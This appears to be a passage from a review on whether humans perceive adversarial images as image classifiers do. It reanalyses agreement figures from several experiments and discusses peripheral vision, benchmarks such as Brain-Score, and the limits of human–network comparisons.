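In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) instead limited people to choosing from a list, because a network has to choose one of its labels even for a meaningless pattern. In most of their eight experiments, they told people that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the machine's answer. The pictures included abstract patterns that AlexNet confidently labelled as objects, altered digits, and photographs with a small perturbed patch in one corner.

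Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with it. The last column below rescales that figure so that zero is guessing and one is complete agreement.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance | Rescaled |
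|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 0.48 |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 0.23 |
| Patterns: guess the machine's answer from 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| Patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| Images like television static: match one of eight to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 0.19 |
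| Altered digits: nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 0.06 |
| Photographs with a perturbed corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Three-dimensional objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 0.19 |

The first column of figures gives a misleading impression of how strongly people agree with the machine. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a guesser expects one match, so two matches count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half the people with exactly one match. If $K$ is the number of matches, the share of pure guessers who would count as agreeing is

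$$P(K \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(K = 1) \approx 0.26 + 0.19 = 0.45$$

The observed 88 and 90 per cent are far above this, so the agreement is real. But none of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with the machine on even half the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues then changed the alternative labels that people chose from. AlexNet labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and people could easily reject a random alternative such as "penguin". Colour and shape were much less help when the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can also contain an orange curve. Across ten pictures, people agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time with random alternatives and 28.5 per cent with the competing ones. Guessing would give 25 per cent. When the study used different pictures that AlexNet had given the same labels, agreement could fall below chance.

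The alternatives were deliberately hard, so 28.5 per cent is no more neutral a measure than 49.8 per cent. But the network's 1,000 labels included all of those alternatives, and it was still more than 99 per cent confident. People seem to use a few visible features to narrow down the possibilities, whereas the network picks just one.

People can guess a picture's label without misperceiving the picture. Zhou and Firestone acknowledge this, and compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* one. The "What is this?" experiment removed any mention of a machine and gave almost the same agreement, so people weren't relying on a theory about machines. But they still had to pick from a list. Zhou and Firestone argue that the network does too, so it may not be recognising the object either. That is a good reason not to take its label as a report of what it "sees",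 but it doesn't show that people and networks process the picture in the same way.

### Choosing between two perturbed images

Veerabadran and colleagues avoided both brief viewing and large perturbations. People saw two versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The limits on the perturbations ranged from 2 to 16 out of 255. Between 389 and 396 people took part in each of three experiments:

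- In one, the photograph already showed the named class, say a cat. One version made the network more confident of "cat", and the other made it less confident.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right.
- In the third, the two versions had perturbations towards different wrong classes, and people were asked about each class in turn.

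People chose the version that the network favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the others (95 per cent intervals). The bias was reliable for every class tested and grew with the size of the perturbation. It also tended to be larger for images that had a larger effect on a network that was not used to make the attack.

If people guessed whenever the perturbation didn't determine their choice, a bias of 6 points means that it determined about one choice in eight. This is good evidence that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as the networks, but it isn't evidence that they make the same mistake. People could say which version of an elephant picture looked more like a clock without believing that it showed one. Veerabadran and colleagues emphasise that the original object dominates what people see, while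 the perturbation dominates the network's answer.

None of these experiments varied eccentricity. Elsayed and colleagues centred their pictures, which were 14.2 degrees wide, on the point of gaze, so the edges were about 7 degrees away. Kamao and colleagues did test several eccentricities. They changed network features until people noticed, but they did not try to change a network's label. No published experiment seems to have shown people adversarial perturbations at controlled eccentricities.

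The paired choice would suit such an experiment, with an eye tracker and a flipped control at each eccentricity. Peripheral vision could reduce the bias by hiding the perturbation, but it could also give the perturbation more influence by hiding the features of the original object. The experiment would need many trials because the effect is small. If the bias fell from 6 points at one eccentricity to 3 at another, it would take about 2,100 choices at each just to bring the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference down to 3 points. Harrington and Deza had 960 trials for each condition in their matching task.

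### Benchmarks and controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers, who worked on the reanalysis of Zhou and Firestone's data, and others hold that a network's score for matching people says little without controlled tests of hypotheses. Ordinary photographs show why. Suppose people recognise animals by a shape measure and a network by a texture measure, and the two have a correlation $\rho$ across photographs. The share of variance in people's responses that the network explains is

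$$R^2 = \rho^2$$

If the correlation were 0.9, the network would explain 81 per cent of the variance without using shape. Giving an image of a cat the texture of elephant skin breaks the correlation, and the apparent match disappears.

The argument for broad benchmarks is that a model of vision should account for many results rather than one striking effect that a researcher picked. Networks also predict activity in the visual cortex better than earlier models did. Even Lonnqvist and colleagues, who criticise the benchmarks, accept this as strong evidence that networks and the visual system share something important.

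They complain that you can't tell what it is from the scores. Some of the top networks on Brain-Score have very different designs but similar scores, perhaps because the recordings are too limited. One part of the benchmark uses only 88 neurons from V4. Firestone adds that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score despite having a human brain.

Controlled experiments also have a weakness, because someone must decide which human effects a model needs to reproduce. Lonnqvist and colleagues think the answer is clear for crowding but not for most visual illusions, which vary greatly from person to person. Controversial stimuli are a compromise, since they are images chosen because the models' predictions differ on them. Funke and colleagues recommend them for this reason, although the selection method can partly determine the result.

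Controlled experiments are more useful than benchmarks for comparing peripheral vision, because the hypothesis is about a particular cause. A benchmark could identify networks worth testing, but a high score would not show that a network loses information for the same reason a person does.

### Limits on a peripheral comparison

In a peripheral comparison, a simulation usually stands in for the human eye. Let $H(x,\varphi)$ be a person's accuracy on photograph $x$ at eccentricity $\varphi$, and let $T_\varphi(x)$ be the simulated peripheral image. If $N$ is the network's accuracy, the measured gap has two parts:

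$$H(x,\varphi) - N(T_\varphi(x)) = \big[H(x,\varphi) - H(T_\varphi(x),0)\big] + \big[H(T_\varphi(x),0) - N(T_\varphi(x))\big]$$

The first bracket is the error of the simulation, and the second is the difference between a person and a network given the same image. Separating the two requires testing people who look directly at the simulated images. The COCO-Periph control did this with only five people, and the simulation error was small. The result also applies only to that task, because a simulation that keeps enough information to detect a wine glass may not keep enough to read a label on it.

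Equal limits don't make a comparison useful if the task is too easy or too hard. With the images from Harrington and Deza's standard network, for example, accuracy had no room to fall. More trials also can't make up for having few pictures. If accuracy varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 24 pictures has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 8 points, however often each person sees them. Differences between observers widen that margin.

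Even when a network's responses closely match people's, the causes can differ. Funke and colleagues mention a network that reproduced the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still picture that people see turning. In people the illusion depends on small eye movements or blinks, which the network doesn't have. In peripheral vision, an observer may miss an object because of poor acuity, pooling with its neighbours or a lack of attention, and any of these can cause more errors farther from the centre of gaze. Experimenters can tell them apart by changing one condition at a time. Enlarging the object should help most if the problem is acuity, moving its neighbours away if it is pooling, and marking the object's location beforehand if it is attention. If a network fails for the same reason as people, the same change should help it too.
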